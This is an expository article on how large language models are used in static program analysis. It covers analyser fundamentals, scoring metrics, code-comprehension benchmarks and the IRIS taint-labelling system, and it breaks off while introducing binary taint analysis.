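# Language models in static analysis: code comprehension and bug finding since 2024

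## What static analysis does and where a language model can enter it

Static analysis is a way to look for bugs in a program without running it. One program, the static analyser, reads the code of another and works out what that code could do. According to *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach's (2025) lecture notes at Aarhus University, compilers have used the technique since the early 1960s to produce faster programs, and its use for finding errors is more recent. While a test shows what the program does on one chosen input, an analyser reasons about many inputs at once, including rare ones for which nobody wrote a test. It produces a list of warnings about places in the code that may contain a bug, and a developer then has to find out which warnings are right.

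A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, including program code, that can answer questions about code or write it. By 2023 researchers had begun to add these models to static analysers, and in some cases to use them instead. Where a model might help depends on how a conventional analyser works and where it goes wrong.

### One function, four representations

The following invented function, in the language C, loads a settings file.

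```c
1   int load_config(const char *path) {
2       char *buf = malloc(256);
3       if (buf == NULL)
4           return -1;
5       if (read_file(path, buf, 256) < 0)
6           return -1;
7       apply_settings(buf);
8       free(buf);
9       return 0;
10  }
```

Line 2 reserves 256 bytes of memory and line 8 frees it. But if `read_file` fails, the function returns at line 6 and the memory stays reserved. This is a memory leak, and a server that reaches line 6 often enough will run out of memory. A test with a readable file would pass because it never reaches line 6.

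An analyser begins by parsing the source code into an abstract syntax tree, in which every construct is a node with its parts below it. The `if` on line 5 becomes a node with two child nodes, one for the comparison (which contains the call to `read_file` and its arguments) and one for the `return`. This tree is enough to find every call to a forbidden function, but it is less convenient for finding the leak, which depends on the order in which statements run.

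The control-flow graph supplies that order. It has a node for each statement and an edge wherever execution can pass from one statement to the next. There are three routes through `load_config`. The first ends at line 4 and is harmless because `malloc` allocated no memory. The longest releases the memory by calling `free` on line 8. The remaining route, through lines 2, 3, 5 and 6, leaks the memory because it never calls `free`.

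A call graph records which functions call which others. Here it has edges from `load_config` to `malloc`, `read_file`, `apply_settings` and `free`, and an interprocedural analysis follows those edges into the other functions. Some edges are hard to determine because a program may not choose which function to call until run time.

Data flow is the route a value takes through a program. Here, the value goes from `malloc` into `buf`, then into the comparison on line 3 and the calls on lines 5, 7 and 8. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for the analyser CodeQL, describes a graph whose nodes are the program elements that carry values at run time, so an expression usually has a node and an `if` statement has none. To find the leak, an analyser follows the pointer along each control-flow path and checks whether the memory is released before the function returns.

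All this depends on facts that are not in the ten lines. The analyser needs a record that `malloc` reserves memory and `free` releases it, and a record of what `read_file` does. Such a statement about a function is called a specification. If `read_file` released the buffer whenever it failed, line 6 would be correct and a warning about it would be a false positive. The documentation of Infer's *Pulse*, a memory-analysis engine, gives almost the same example. A function allocates memory, passes the pointer to third-party code that Pulse can't access, and never frees the memory. Because the unknown code might have freed it, Pulse discards the fact of the allocation and reports no leak. The same page also gives an example of the opposite error, a false positive. The unknown code always stores the number 5, and a null-pointer error would occur only if the number were not 5. Pulse has no record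 that the code stores 5, so it reports an error that can never happen.

### Taint analysis

`load_config` could also have a security flaw unrelated to memory. If a web server passes it a file name from a visitor's request, nothing in the function stops the visitor from naming a file outside the settings directory. Taint analysis looks for this kind of flow. The request is the source, the operation that opens the file is the sink, and a function that rejects names outside the permitted directory would be a sanitiser. The analyser issues a warning when data can travel from source to sink without passing through a sanitiser.

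Ordinary data-flow analysis stops at `y = x + 1` because `y` no longer holds the value of `x`, but taint tracking, as GitHub describes it, continues to `y` because whoever controls `x` still influences it. According to *InspectJS* (Dutta, Lahiri and colleagues, 2021), the method is attractive because engineers build the tracking machinery once and then reuse it for many kinds of vulnerability by changing the lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers. The paper also calls writing those lists "more of an art than a science". A missing sink leads to missed bugs, and a missing sanitiser leads to spurious warnings.

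### Why no analyser is exact

Better engineering cannot remove all of these errors. Rice's theorem of 1953 states, roughly, that no program can answer any interesting question about program behaviour correctly for every program. Møller and Schwartzbach illustrate it with a variable that starts at 17 and changes to 18 only if some arbitrary program halts. An analyser that could always tell whether the variable stays at 17 could also tell whether any program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible. The same argument would apply to the leak if `load_config` ran an arbitrary program just before line 6, because the leak on that route would then occur only if the program halted.

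Møller and Schwartzbach show that deciding whether a program can fail is impossible in general even for programs that always halt. Suppose that a program P could decide this for every always-halting program. Given any program T, build a program S that runs T on T's own text for as many steps as S's input is long, and fails if and only if T has accepted by then. S always halts, and some input makes it fail exactly when T accepts its own text. Now let M be the program that takes T as input, builds S, runs P on S, and accepts exactly when P outputs that S cannot fail. M then accepts T exactly when T does not accept its own text. If T is M itself, M accepts its own text exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction, so P cannot exist.

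An automatic tool must therefore fail on some programs. *Abstract Interpretation*, a page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, says that the tool may run forever, leave out possible executions, or raise false alarms. Most analysers avoid running forever by approximating. An over-approximation covers every real execution and some impossible ones, so it misses no bug of the kind it looks for but produces false positives. An under-approximation covers only some real executions, so its warnings are correct but it misses bugs.

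Suppose `load_config` is changed to allocate the buffer only if `n > 0` and later free it only if `n > 0`. An analyser that treats the two tests as independent considers four paths, including one that allocates the buffer but never frees it, and so warns of a leak. No real execution can take that path as long as `n` stays the same. Checking whether each path is feasible would remove the warning, but every further test can double the number of paths, so twenty tests in a row can produce about a million.

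Sources disagree on what makes an analysis "sound". Simon Fraser University's *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis* calls an analysis sound if it finds every violation, while teaching slides from Lund University equate soundness with perfect precision, which is nearly the reverse. Møller and Schwartzbach explain that the meaning depends on how the output is used. Soundness means never missing an error in a verifier, but never reporting a false one in a testing tool. They add that analysers for real languages often give up soundness to gain precision and speed. A working bug finder usually misses some errors and reports some false ones.

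### Five conventional analysers

The static analysis tools that recur in research on language models work in different ways. CodeQL turns a codebase into a database that holds its syntax tree, control-flow graph and data-flow graph, which an engineer can search with queries written in QL, according to GitHub's *About CodeQL*. Semgrep matches code against rules that resemble code, and its taint rules work within a single function unless the user has the Pro version. Infer, which Facebook released as open source, uses separation logic to reason about small parts of memory independently. It looks for problems such as null-pointer dereferences and leaks in Java, C, C++ and Objective-C. SpotBugs searches Java programs for what its *Introduction* calls "bug patterns", and it analyzes the compiled bytecode rather than the source, according to the tutorial site Baeldung.

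The Clang Static Analyzer is part of the LLVM compiler project and covers C, C++ and Objective-C. LLVM's *Clang Static Analyzer* describes it as interprocedural and based on symbolic execution, meaning it follows individual paths through the code, using symbols for unknown values. One of its checkers, described in LLVM's *clang-analyzer-unix.Malloc*, traces memory between `malloc` and `free` and is meant to find leaks like the one on line 6. LLVM acknowledges that the analyser limits how much it checks so that it can finish in reasonable time, that false positive rates vary widely between checks, and that it finds only the kinds of bug it was engineered to find.

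### Scoring an analyser

Suppose a program contains 20 bugs and an analyser issues 100 warnings, 12 of which each point to a different real bug. The analyser's precision is 12% and its recall is 60%. Suppose a filter then deletes 80 of the warnings, 78 false and two real.

| Measure | Definition | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | real bugs reported ÷ all warnings | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
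| False discovery rate | false warnings ÷ all warnings | 88 ÷ 100 = 88% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| Recall | real bugs reported ÷ all real bugs | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 20% | 50% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. In this example it rises from 20% to 50%, even though the developer now learns of two fewer bugs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed bug does and how many warnings developers would have read.

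The false discovery rate is easy to confuse with the false positive rate in its statistical sense, which is the number of false warnings divided by the number of harmless places in the code. If the program had 10,000 places that the analyser might flag, 9,980 of them harmless, the 88 false warnings would give a false positive rate of 0.9%. Both rates describe the same tool, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

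Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. According to the Lund slides, the number of missed bugs is usually impossible to determine. Researchers therefore measure recall against a set of known bugs, called the ground truth, and the result depends on the quality of that set. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, define recall as the share of known vulnerabilities that a tool correctly explains. They pair it with "overhead", the number of reports a person would read for each known vulnerability found. In the invented example, overhead is a little over eight (100 ÷ 12) before the filter and two after it. They count every report that matches no known vulnerability as wrong, although some may be real, unrecorded bugs, so the measure is pessimistic.

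### Machine learning before language models

Attempts to learn what engineers would otherwise write by hand predate language models. InspectJS looks for sinks missing from CodeQL's JavaScript specifications. It builds on a system called Seldon, which is a refinement of an earlier one called Merlin. Seldon searches a large body of code for triples in which data flows from a possible source through a possible sanitiser into a possible sink. Programmers usually have a reason to sanitise a value, so two known members of a triple are evidence about the third.

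Seldon turns this into an optimisation problem. Each program element gets three scores between 0 and 1, for being a source, a sanitiser and a sink, and the scores of elements with known roles are fixed in advance. If a sanitiser feeds a sink, a constraint requires at least one element feeding the sanitiser to score as a source. Real code does not always satisfy these constraints, so each has a slack term that allows small violations. The solver minimises the sum of the slack terms and the scores, which keeps a score low unless the constraints push it up.

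Dutta and colleagues give an example from Mongoose, a database library. CodeQL's handwritten specifications listed the method `findByIdAndUpdate` as a sink but not the similar `findOneAndUpdate`, so the analyser would have missed unsafe uses of the second. InspectJS helped to identify the gap, and the missing entry has since been added to CodeQL. The statistics can also make a harmless function look like a sink. For example, `console.log` only prints a message, but it often appears where a sink might. InspectJS therefore lowers the score of candidates that do not resemble known sinks, and an engineer makes the final decision.

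Others applied learning to different parts of the process. Garg and Sengamedu (2022) synthesised code-quality rules from examples, and *Learning to Reduce False Positives in Analytic Bug Detectors* (2022) dealt with sorting warnings. A language model adds general knowledge of what functions are for, which these systems mostly lacked. For example, its training text is likely to contain many explanations of `console.log`.

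### Five places for a language model

*A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 17 systems for finding vulnerabilities, in which models do jobs such as identifying taint sinks, analysing paths and pruning false alarms. For 12 of the 17, the best-performing model was a version of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. A system can use a model at one or more of five points in the analysis.

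Before the analysis runs, a model can read unfamiliar functions and write specifications stating which of them allocate memory or act as sources or sinks. Wang and colleagues describe a system called IRIS, in which conventional analysis extracts candidate functions and the model labels them for a particular CWE category. The analyser still does the tracing, but one wrong label can affect every place in the program that uses the function.

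**Checkers.** A model can write the rule that the analyzer applies, such as a CodeQL query or a new checker for the Clang Static Analyzer. KNighter (Yang et al., 2025) is an early system that does this, and *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write checkers. A finished checker is ordinary code, so an engineer can read it, try it on known bugs and run it many times without calling the model again.

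In **triage**, the model judges which warnings are real after the analyser has finished. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studies this task in an industrial setting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) points out that a single feasible execution is enough to confirm a bug, whereas dismissing a warning means ruling out every such execution. A plausible explanation from a model does not do that, so Evident, the system in that paper, restricts the model to building a small test harness around the suspect Linux kernel code. A conventional analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then examines the harness, and Evident drops the warning only if the harness passes validation and Eva rules out the error.

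**Tracing data flow.** A model can also perform the central step of the analysis, following values through the code, as in LLMDFA (2024), by Chengpeng Wang and colleagues. For `load_config`, it would have to work out that the pointer from line 2 reaches `free` on one route but not on another. The designers of a conventional analysis can choose an approximation that produces only false positives or only missed bugs, but there is no guarantee that a model's errors will all be of one kind.

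**Reading the repository.** Finally, a model can search for bugs without a conventional analyser. One reason to try this is that some flaws have no pattern to match. Liu and Böhme discuss a login function that returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that outsiders cannot discover who has an account. However, it performs a slow password calculation only when the user exists, so the response time can reveal whether an account exists. To notice this, an analyser would need some representation of what a login is for. Of the 50 recent vulnerabilities in their test set, 21 could not be expressed as general static-analysis patterns. Their own system, Creed, reads one function at a time, and they acknowledge that code elsewhere may already prevent a problem that looks real inside the function. Systems such as RepoAudit (2025), by Guo and colleagues, let an agent audit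 code across the whole repository, including a function's callers.

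## How well language models understand what code does

All five uses depend on a model reading code correctly. Finding bugs is weak evidence that it does, since a model can recognise a suspicious-looking function without following what the function does. Writing code well is also weak evidence. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) found that models with strong results on ordinary coding tasks did poorly at producing a program's syntax tree, call graph or data flow.

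Researchers test how well a model understands code by showing it a short program, asking a question that has a definite answer, and comparing the reply with a reference. The reference may be a conventional analyser's output, labels that people have checked, or a record of what happened when the program ran. These references can disagree about the same line of code, and some low scores reflect that disagreement more than any misreading by the model.

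### Syntax and control flow

The easiest task is to recover the syntax tree of a piece of code such as `int x = a + b;`. The widest study is *Exploring Code Analysis*, by Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023), whose 2026 revision covers 21 models, up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all from 2025). On 75 small handwritten programs in C, Java, Python and the blockchain language Solidity, GPT-5 produced an acceptable tree for 92%, and CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, did so for 65%. The standard was fairly generous, since a tree could pass with up to 30% of its core statements missing on the study's measure. A conventional parser does this task without error, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline for harder tasks.

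The models did slightly worse on control-flow graphs. The best model's graphs passed for 68 of the 75 programs, and CodeLlama-13B's for 36. In one failed graph, the model left out the edge from the body of a `while` loop back to its condition, so the loop no longer repeats. The strongest models mostly made small mistakes like this, such as joining two branches in the wrong place, while the weakest often invented whole blocks of code.

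### Call graphs and types

A call graph is harder because the name used in a call may not be the name of the function that runs. *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues, 2024) gives a Python example in which a variable, `func_ref`, first holds the function `create_str` and later the built-in function `len`. The program calls `func_ref("Hello!")` after each assignment, and the model has to work out which function each call runs.

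They compared 24 models with conventional tools. On 599 call-graph entries in Python, the conventional tool PyCG matched the reference for 569, Mistral Large for 518 and GPT-4o for 486 (both models date from 2024). PyCG took less than half a second for the whole set and Mistral Large nearly nine minutes. The difference in matches was much larger when the task was to identify which function each call site led to, as in the `func_ref` example. On that task, HeaderGen, another conventional tool, matched 326 of 357 entries and Mistral Large matched 102.

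The Python result makes PyCG look slightly better than it is, because its developers wrote that set of test programs. In JavaScript, the best tool, Jelly, led Mistral Large by only 490 to 458 out of 596. An older tool, TAJS, crashed or aborted on 102 of the 126 programs because it does not support modern JavaScript. A model is not limited to a fixed set of language features, which is an advantage where the conventional tools are out of date.

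The models did better at inferring types, which means working out what kind of value a variable holds at a given line. In the example, the first call returns a string and the second returns an integer. Venkatesh and colleagues found that the best models beat both HeaderGen and HiTyper, a system that combines static rules with a neural network. GPT-4o did best on the original 860 questions and Mistral Large on a generated set of 77,268. One likely reason is that variable names and usage patterns reveal much more about types than about which function a reassigned variable refers to.

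Newer models still make many mistakes when predicting which function calls a program will make. For *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took files from more than 1,600 open-source repositories, had GPT-5.4 add a short driver so that each would run on its own, and recorded every call during the run. The model being tested sees the source and lists the calls that each function makes when the program runs. The programs average about 40 to 60 lines, depending on the language. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, came first of ten models with an average F1 of 72.9%. It scored 79.1% in Python, 74.9% in Java and 64.8% in JavaScript. GPT-5.4 averaged 60.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31.8%, because it named fewer than a quarter of the calls that took place.

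Opus 4.6 found 82% of the real calls, but about a third of the calls it listed were wrong. Li and colleagues looked at a sample of these errors. In one JavaScript program, a function calls `inherit` only if a condition fails. The driver's input always satisfies the condition, so `inherit` never ran. Listing it was correctly counted as an error because the question was about one execution, but a static analyser has to allow for every input, so its call graph should include the call. In a Java program, Opus listed the `close` method of the declared interface, `Directory`, instead of the recorded class, `ZipRODirectory`. Other errors were purely of format, such as listing a class name when the program created an object.

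Training results also suggest that format and convention account for much of the score. After training on 8,454 examples from the same benchmark, a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, went from 9.5% to 65.1%, ahead of GPT-5.4 without that training. The small model is unlikely to understand programs better than GPT-5.4 does. Li and colleagues attribute the small models' large gains to "bookkeeping".

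### Data and control dependence

Bug finding relies more on how one part of a function affects another. A variable is data-dependent on a second variable if its value comes from the second, directly or through a chain of assignments. A statement is control-dependent on a condition if the condition decides whether the statement runs. In `load_config`, the call to `free` on line 8 is control-dependent on the test on line 5, because the function returns early if reading fails. Information flow combines the two. If a program sets `y` to 0 when `x` is 0 and to 1 otherwise, then `y` carries information about `x` even though the program never copies `x` into `y`.

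Early results were poor. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (2024) found that models such as Code Llama and GPT-3.5 were better at identifying control dependence than data dependence, because keywords like `if` and `while` make control dependence explicit. MagicCoder could not identify any data-dependent pair of statements in one test snippet.

*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the main benchmark for these tasks. Its 12,553 questions are derived from 180 annotated functions in C/C++, Java and Python. Two people checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. In the sample question on the conference poster, the model must decide whether the value of `rq` at line 12 of a loop affects the value of `lc` at line 10. It does, even though line 12 comes later, because `rq` determines `nx` on line 14, `nx` determines `nc` on line 15,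 and line 10 subtracts `nc` from `lc` on the next pass through the loop. The model has to answer yes or no and, if yes, give the route. In a separate kind of question, it has to list every variable that affects `lc`.

These are overall scores on a subset of 1,584 questions, for five of the ten models:

| Model | Yes or no (F1) | Route entirely correct | Full list entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
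| OpenAI o3 | 92.6% | 72.8% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 84.0% | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.1% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 43.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

The scores in the last column are low partly because one omission from a list makes the whole answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76% of the lists right for control dependence, 49% for data dependence and 27% for information flow. The lists also grow in that order, from an average of 4.0 items to 7.7 and then 17.0. If a model finds each item with probability *p*, independently, and adds no false ones, it completes a list of *n* items with probability *pⁿ*. All three of Gemini's scores correspond to a *p* of between 0.91 and 0.93. This rough arithmetic suggests that the model was about equally reliable per item on all three tasks, and that its scores fell because the lists were longer. An analyser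 that must find every route to a sink is likewise more likely to miss one when there are more routes.

Some features of the code made the task harder. The share of correct routes was 24 to 45 percentage points lower, depending on the model, for functions with many conditions than for functions with few. Scores were 9 to 16 points lower for long functions than for short ones. When the influence ran from a later line to an earlier one, as in the sample question, F1 fell by as much as 49.5 points (for Claude 3.7). Early exits such as `return` and `break` lowered scores on the list questions by up to 22 points, and the leak in `load_config` depends on such an exit.

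Xie and colleagues tell the model to assume that any branch might be taken, whatever the values involved, while Li and colleagues ask only for calls that really happen. A model that ignored a branch because it could never run would lose marks on the first benchmark and gain them on the second, so the two measure slightly different abilities. The *CoRe* functions are also at most 100 lines long, come from programming contests and call only library code, so good results on them do not show how well a model follows a value from one function into another.

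### Pointers and tainted data

Suppose a C program sets the pointer `p` to the address of `a` if some condition holds and to the address of `b` otherwise. An analyser needs to work out which variables `p` might refer to before it can tell whether two pointers can refer to the same memory, and therefore whether freeing one makes the other unsafe to use.

Ma and colleagues put 342 such questions about 40 C programs to their 21 models, taking the reference answers from the analyser Frama-C. They scored each reply by dividing the number of variables it shared with the reference answer by the number that appeared in either. If the reference is {`a`, `b`} and the model answers only `a`, it scores 0.5. GPT-5-mini had the highest average, 0.552, followed by GPT-5 at 0.516. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.29. Most replies were either entirely right or entirely wrong. Frama-C over-approximates, so a model could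 occasionally lose marks for correctly leaving out an impossible target, but that is unlikely to explain scores this low.

Ma and colleagues tested data dependence and taint on 38 real projects, a mixture of Java libraries and Solidity contracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.898 on data dependence, but the best taint score was 0.761, from GPT-5-nano, and several models fell below 0.5, the score they give for guessing. General capability did not predict the result. GPT-5 scored only 0.545 on taint, well below GPT-5-nano, its smallest version. Models tended to treat any parameter of a public function as attacker-controlled, and they often missed sanitisers. Scores also varied widely between projects, from about 0 to 0.8 for taint, so a model's average score is a poor guide to how it will do on the next codebase.

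The reference answers came from the analysers Slither and Joern, which make mistakes. These figures therefore measure how often a model agrees with a conventional analyser, and cannot show that a model does better than one.

### Predicting what happens at run time

In the most familiar comprehension test, a model reads a function and predicts its output for a given input, such as what `load_config` returns if `read_file` fails. CRUXEval, a Python benchmark from 2024, works this way. Xie and colleagues object that such tests cover only the branches that one input executes.

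The test programs have also tended to be simple. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) argue that results on them may not carry over to real software, which has nested constructs, third-party libraries and complicated data types. Their RE2-Bench has 1,101 problems, 195 of them from mature projects. *RepoReasoner*, a benchmark from 2026, requires the model to gather information from several files. The model must predict a function's final output and the sequence of files that an execution passes through.

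A harder question is why a test is "flaky", meaning it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code. Ma and colleagues evaluated models on 65 flaky Java tests with known causes of 13 kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, identifying the cause correctly for 43% of the tests, against about 8% for random guessing. Models blamed asynchronous waiting far too often, including for tests whose real problem was floating-point arithmetic. Ma and colleagues think words such as "async", "await" and "thread" led the models to that answer.

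### Surface cues

If a model relies on words like these, changing them should change its answer. Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, using models including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023. Renaming functions or variables could produce wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions could do so in 17%. SV-TrustEval-C, a benchmark of C code with deliberate changes to structure and meaning, followed a year later, and its developers concluded that models depended more on matching patterns than on logic.

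A fairer test of understanding also includes small edits that change what a program does. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` in integer arithmetic does not affect behaviour, while changing `<` to `<=` moves a boundary and may introduce a bug. Ma and colleagues gave models 200 pairs of C or Java programs that differ by one such edit, half of them equivalent, and asked whether the two versions always behave alike. GPT-4o scored 0.54 without worked examples in the prompt, barely better than guessing. Some 2025 models did much better, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.925 and GPT-5 at 0.885, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.66. The paper's abstract puts reasoning about run-time behaviour below 70%, which fits the results on flaky tests but not the Gemini and GPT-5 scores here.

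The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy, sometimes unpredictably. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the accuracy of the older o1-mini by 23 points but lowered that of GPT-5-mini by 6.5 points, mostly because GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected more equivalent pairs.

Pairing a vulnerable function with its fixed version applies the same idea to security. The fix for `load_config` adds one line, a call to `free(buf)` before the `return` on line 6. A model that reports a leak in both versions gets one of the two right without showing that it can identify what the leak depends on. If credit is given only when both answers are correct, the model scores nothing for that pair.

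Rewriting a whole function is a harder test than editing a token. *CoRE* (2026), which is unrelated to *CoRe*, tests whether a model reasons equally well about code that does the same thing in different ways, and whether it can follow the intermediate steps as well as predict the result. Its tasks come from existing Python benchmarks, which models may have seen in training. Even so, eight leading models showed a "pronounced robustness gap" between implementations and what the paper calls "superficial execution". So the problem that Ullah and colleagues found in 2024 was smaller in some tests by 2026 but still present.

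### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

The *CoRe* results imply that o3 often gave a faulty reason for a correct verdict about information flow. Its yes-or-no answers had an F1 of 92%, but only 52% of the routes it gave between variables were entirely correct. An F1 that high means that at most about 15% of its yes answers were false, so in at least a third of them o3 was right that one variable affected the other but wrong about how. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 69% of its routes correct.

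Asking a model to explain its answer can also change the answer. Xie and colleagues found that models were more likely to claim a dependence existed when they also had to give its path. When asked only for yes or no, the models had higher precision and lower recall. A bug finder that requires an explanation with every answer may therefore produce more false positives, each with a plausible explanation.

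Livshits describes a plausible misreading of this kind in *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay about language models and program checking. Little CMS, a library for managing colour, has a function that checks whether a pixel format suits a colour space by comparing their colour models. Two formats with the same colour model normally have the same number of channels, so the check appears to guarantee that the channel counts match, and a language model that reads no further will call the code safe. But for a wildcard meaning "any colour model", the function returns true without comparing anything. The explanation "the function validates the format" is therefore accurate except in the wildcard case, where the channel counts may differ. Livshits gives no failure rate for particular language models, so the example doesn't show how common the error is.

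It also shows that developers need explanations they can check. "The input is validated" is too vague to check, but "The channel counts must be equal because the colour models are equal" states an assumption, and someone who knows the wildcard branch can immediately see that it fails. A data-flow route is even easier to check because each step points to two lines of code, and a reader can confirm or reject each step separately.

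Whether developers benefit is much less clear. Ma and colleagues had two specialists judge whether a model's graphs would let a reader understand the program without looking at the source. They treated omissions as minor if the main structure survived, but failed graphs with invented calls or branches because false information misleads whoever uses it next. That standard is sensible for written explanations too. But it relies on experts' judgement of quality, and none of these benchmarks tested whether explanations helped working developers sort warnings faster or make fewer mistakes.

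## Models that tell an analyser which functions matter

Models did worst on long tasks, such as listing every variable that affects another. Deciding whether a function returns untrusted data is a much shorter task, and as with types, the function's name and usage offer many clues. Several systems therefore use the model only to label functions in this way and leave a conventional analyser to trace the data.

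### Missing entries

CodeQL lacked a sink for the Mongoose database library, and it also lacked the specifications needed to find a flaw in cron-utils, a Java library that handles schedules. A string from a user enters through the function `isValid`, fails to parse, and ends up in an error message. The library then passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, a method from another library that can execute expressions it finds in the text. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) report in *IRIS* that CodeQL missed the flaw, although it comes with handwritten specifications for more than 360 Java library modules.

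Leak detectors have the same weakness. *Boosting Static Resource Leak Detection via LLM-based Resource-Oriented Intention Inference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an Android program that opens an `AndroidHttpClient` and never closes it. All eight detectors in an earlier comparison missed the leak because none had that class on its list.

Incomplete specifications also affect newer tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents a taint analyser for automation scripts. The analyser missed 13 flaws that rival tools found, mainly because its taint specifications and sink patterns were incomplete and its ability to follow data through scripts was limited.

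### How IRIS works

IRIS takes a Java project and one kind of weakness, such as path traversal, which lets a visitor reach a file outside the permitted directory. CodeQL first collects candidate sources and sinks. Any external method that returns a value might be a source, and any argument to an external method might be a sink. The parameters of the project's own public functions might also be sources, because another program could pass them untrusted data. To limit the candidates, IRIS includes a public function only if a unit test calls it directly, and it ignores testing libraries.

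The model then labels the candidates. For external methods, the prompt describes the weakness, gives three or four worked examples, and lists 30 methods by package, class, name and signature. The model must identify the sources, the sinks and the "taint propagators", which pass tainted data along, and give the dangerous argument for each sink. It does not see the methods' code, so it relies on their names and on what it learned about the libraries in training. For the project's own functions, the prompt includes documentation and a summary of the project, and the model must identify which functions another program might call with malicious input.

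IRIS converts each label into a CodeQL condition that matches one parameter, return value or argument of one method. It inserts these conditions into a query template that Li and colleagues wrote for the weakness being checked. For cron-utils, the labels make the first parameter of `isValid` a source and the first argument of `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate` a sink. Sanitisers come from the template rather than from the model's labels. For example, the path-traversal template stops following a value once it becomes a number, since a number cannot hold a file path.

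CodeQL runs the query and returns every route from a labelled source to a labelled sink. The model then reviews each route. It receives five lines of code on either side of the source and the sink, plus up to ten of the steps between them, and gives an explanation followed by a verdict. In cron-utils, CodeQL returned eight routes and the model rejected five. The three it kept included the one that leads to the known flaw. In the published example of a review, however, GPT-4's verdict is that the code is vulnerable, even though its explanation calls it "speculative" to confirm a vulnerability from this data flow alone.

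*Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots for static analysis, argues that IRIS benefits from having the model produce only labels and no query code, but notes that none of the systems it reviews had been tested in a controlled comparison of different levels of model involvement. In *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection*, Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues (2026) have since divided the labelling for JavaScript among several agents.

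### IRIS against plain CodeQL

Li and colleagues tested IRIS on CWE-Bench-Java, their own collection of 120 known vulnerabilities in real projects. These are the results for CodeQL alone and for IRIS with each of seven models, which date from 2023 and 2024:

| System | Vulnerabilities found (of 120) | Average false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 27 | 90.0% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 55 | 84.8% |
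| IRIS with Llama 3 70B | 54 | 91.0% |
| IRIS with DeepSeekCoder 7B | 52 | 95.4% |
| IRIS with GPT-3.5 | 47 | 90.4% |
| IRIS with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47 | 92.4% |
| IRIS with Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 91.2% |
| IRIS with Llama 3 8B | 41 | 95.6% |

Every model found many more vulnerabilities than CodeQL did alone, but only GPT-4 also lowered the false discovery rate. The largest relative gain was in code injection, the category of the cron-utils flaw, where CodeQL found none of the 21 vulnerabilities and IRIS with GPT-4 found eight. In path traversal, where CodeQL's own specifications were fairly good, the number found rose from 22 to 31 out of 55.

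The false discovery rates are pessimistic, like Liu and Böhme's overhead measure, because a route counts as correct only if it passes through code that developers changed to fix the known vulnerability. Li and colleagues checked 50 random warnings from the GPT-4 version by hand and found a "potential attack surface" in 27, which would put the rate at 46%. That figure is probably too low, since a potential attack surface is not a confirmed vulnerability. Each tool's average leaves out projects where it reported nothing, so the averages cover different projects.

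A further experiment replaced GPT-4's labels with CodeQL's for either sources or sinks. With GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, the system found 36 vulnerabilities. With CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks, it found 24, slightly fewer than CodeQL alone. It reached 55 only when GPT-4 labelled both. This makes sense because a new sink is of little use if the analyser does not recognise the source of the data that reaches it.

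The labels alone may not account for every success. Li and colleagues also patched CodeQL so that it follows data from a `throw` statement to the code that catches the exception. The cron-utils string takes that route, so finding the flaw probably required both the patch and the labels.

IRIS with GPT-4 also found four previously unknown vulnerabilities when Li and colleagues ran it on current versions of 30 projects. CodeQL alone found none of them. One was in the data-storage system Alluxio, where CodeQL lacked a source label for a function that restores a database from a checkpoint file.

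IRIS would have missed some vulnerabilities even with better labels. In one known vulnerability, untrusted data determines whether the program calls `exit(1)`, but no data flows into the call, so there is no taint path to find. In another, the program writes tainted data to a temporary file and later reads it back, and CodeQL does not connect the two operations.

All these scores come from the developers of IRIS. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) later independently compared systems of this type with conventional analysers.

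### Programs without source code

Labelling functions is harder when only the compiled program is available, as is often the case for router and camera firmware. A decompiler can recover something like source code, but without the comments and most of the meaningful names. In *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced LATTE, an early attempt to use a model for this task.

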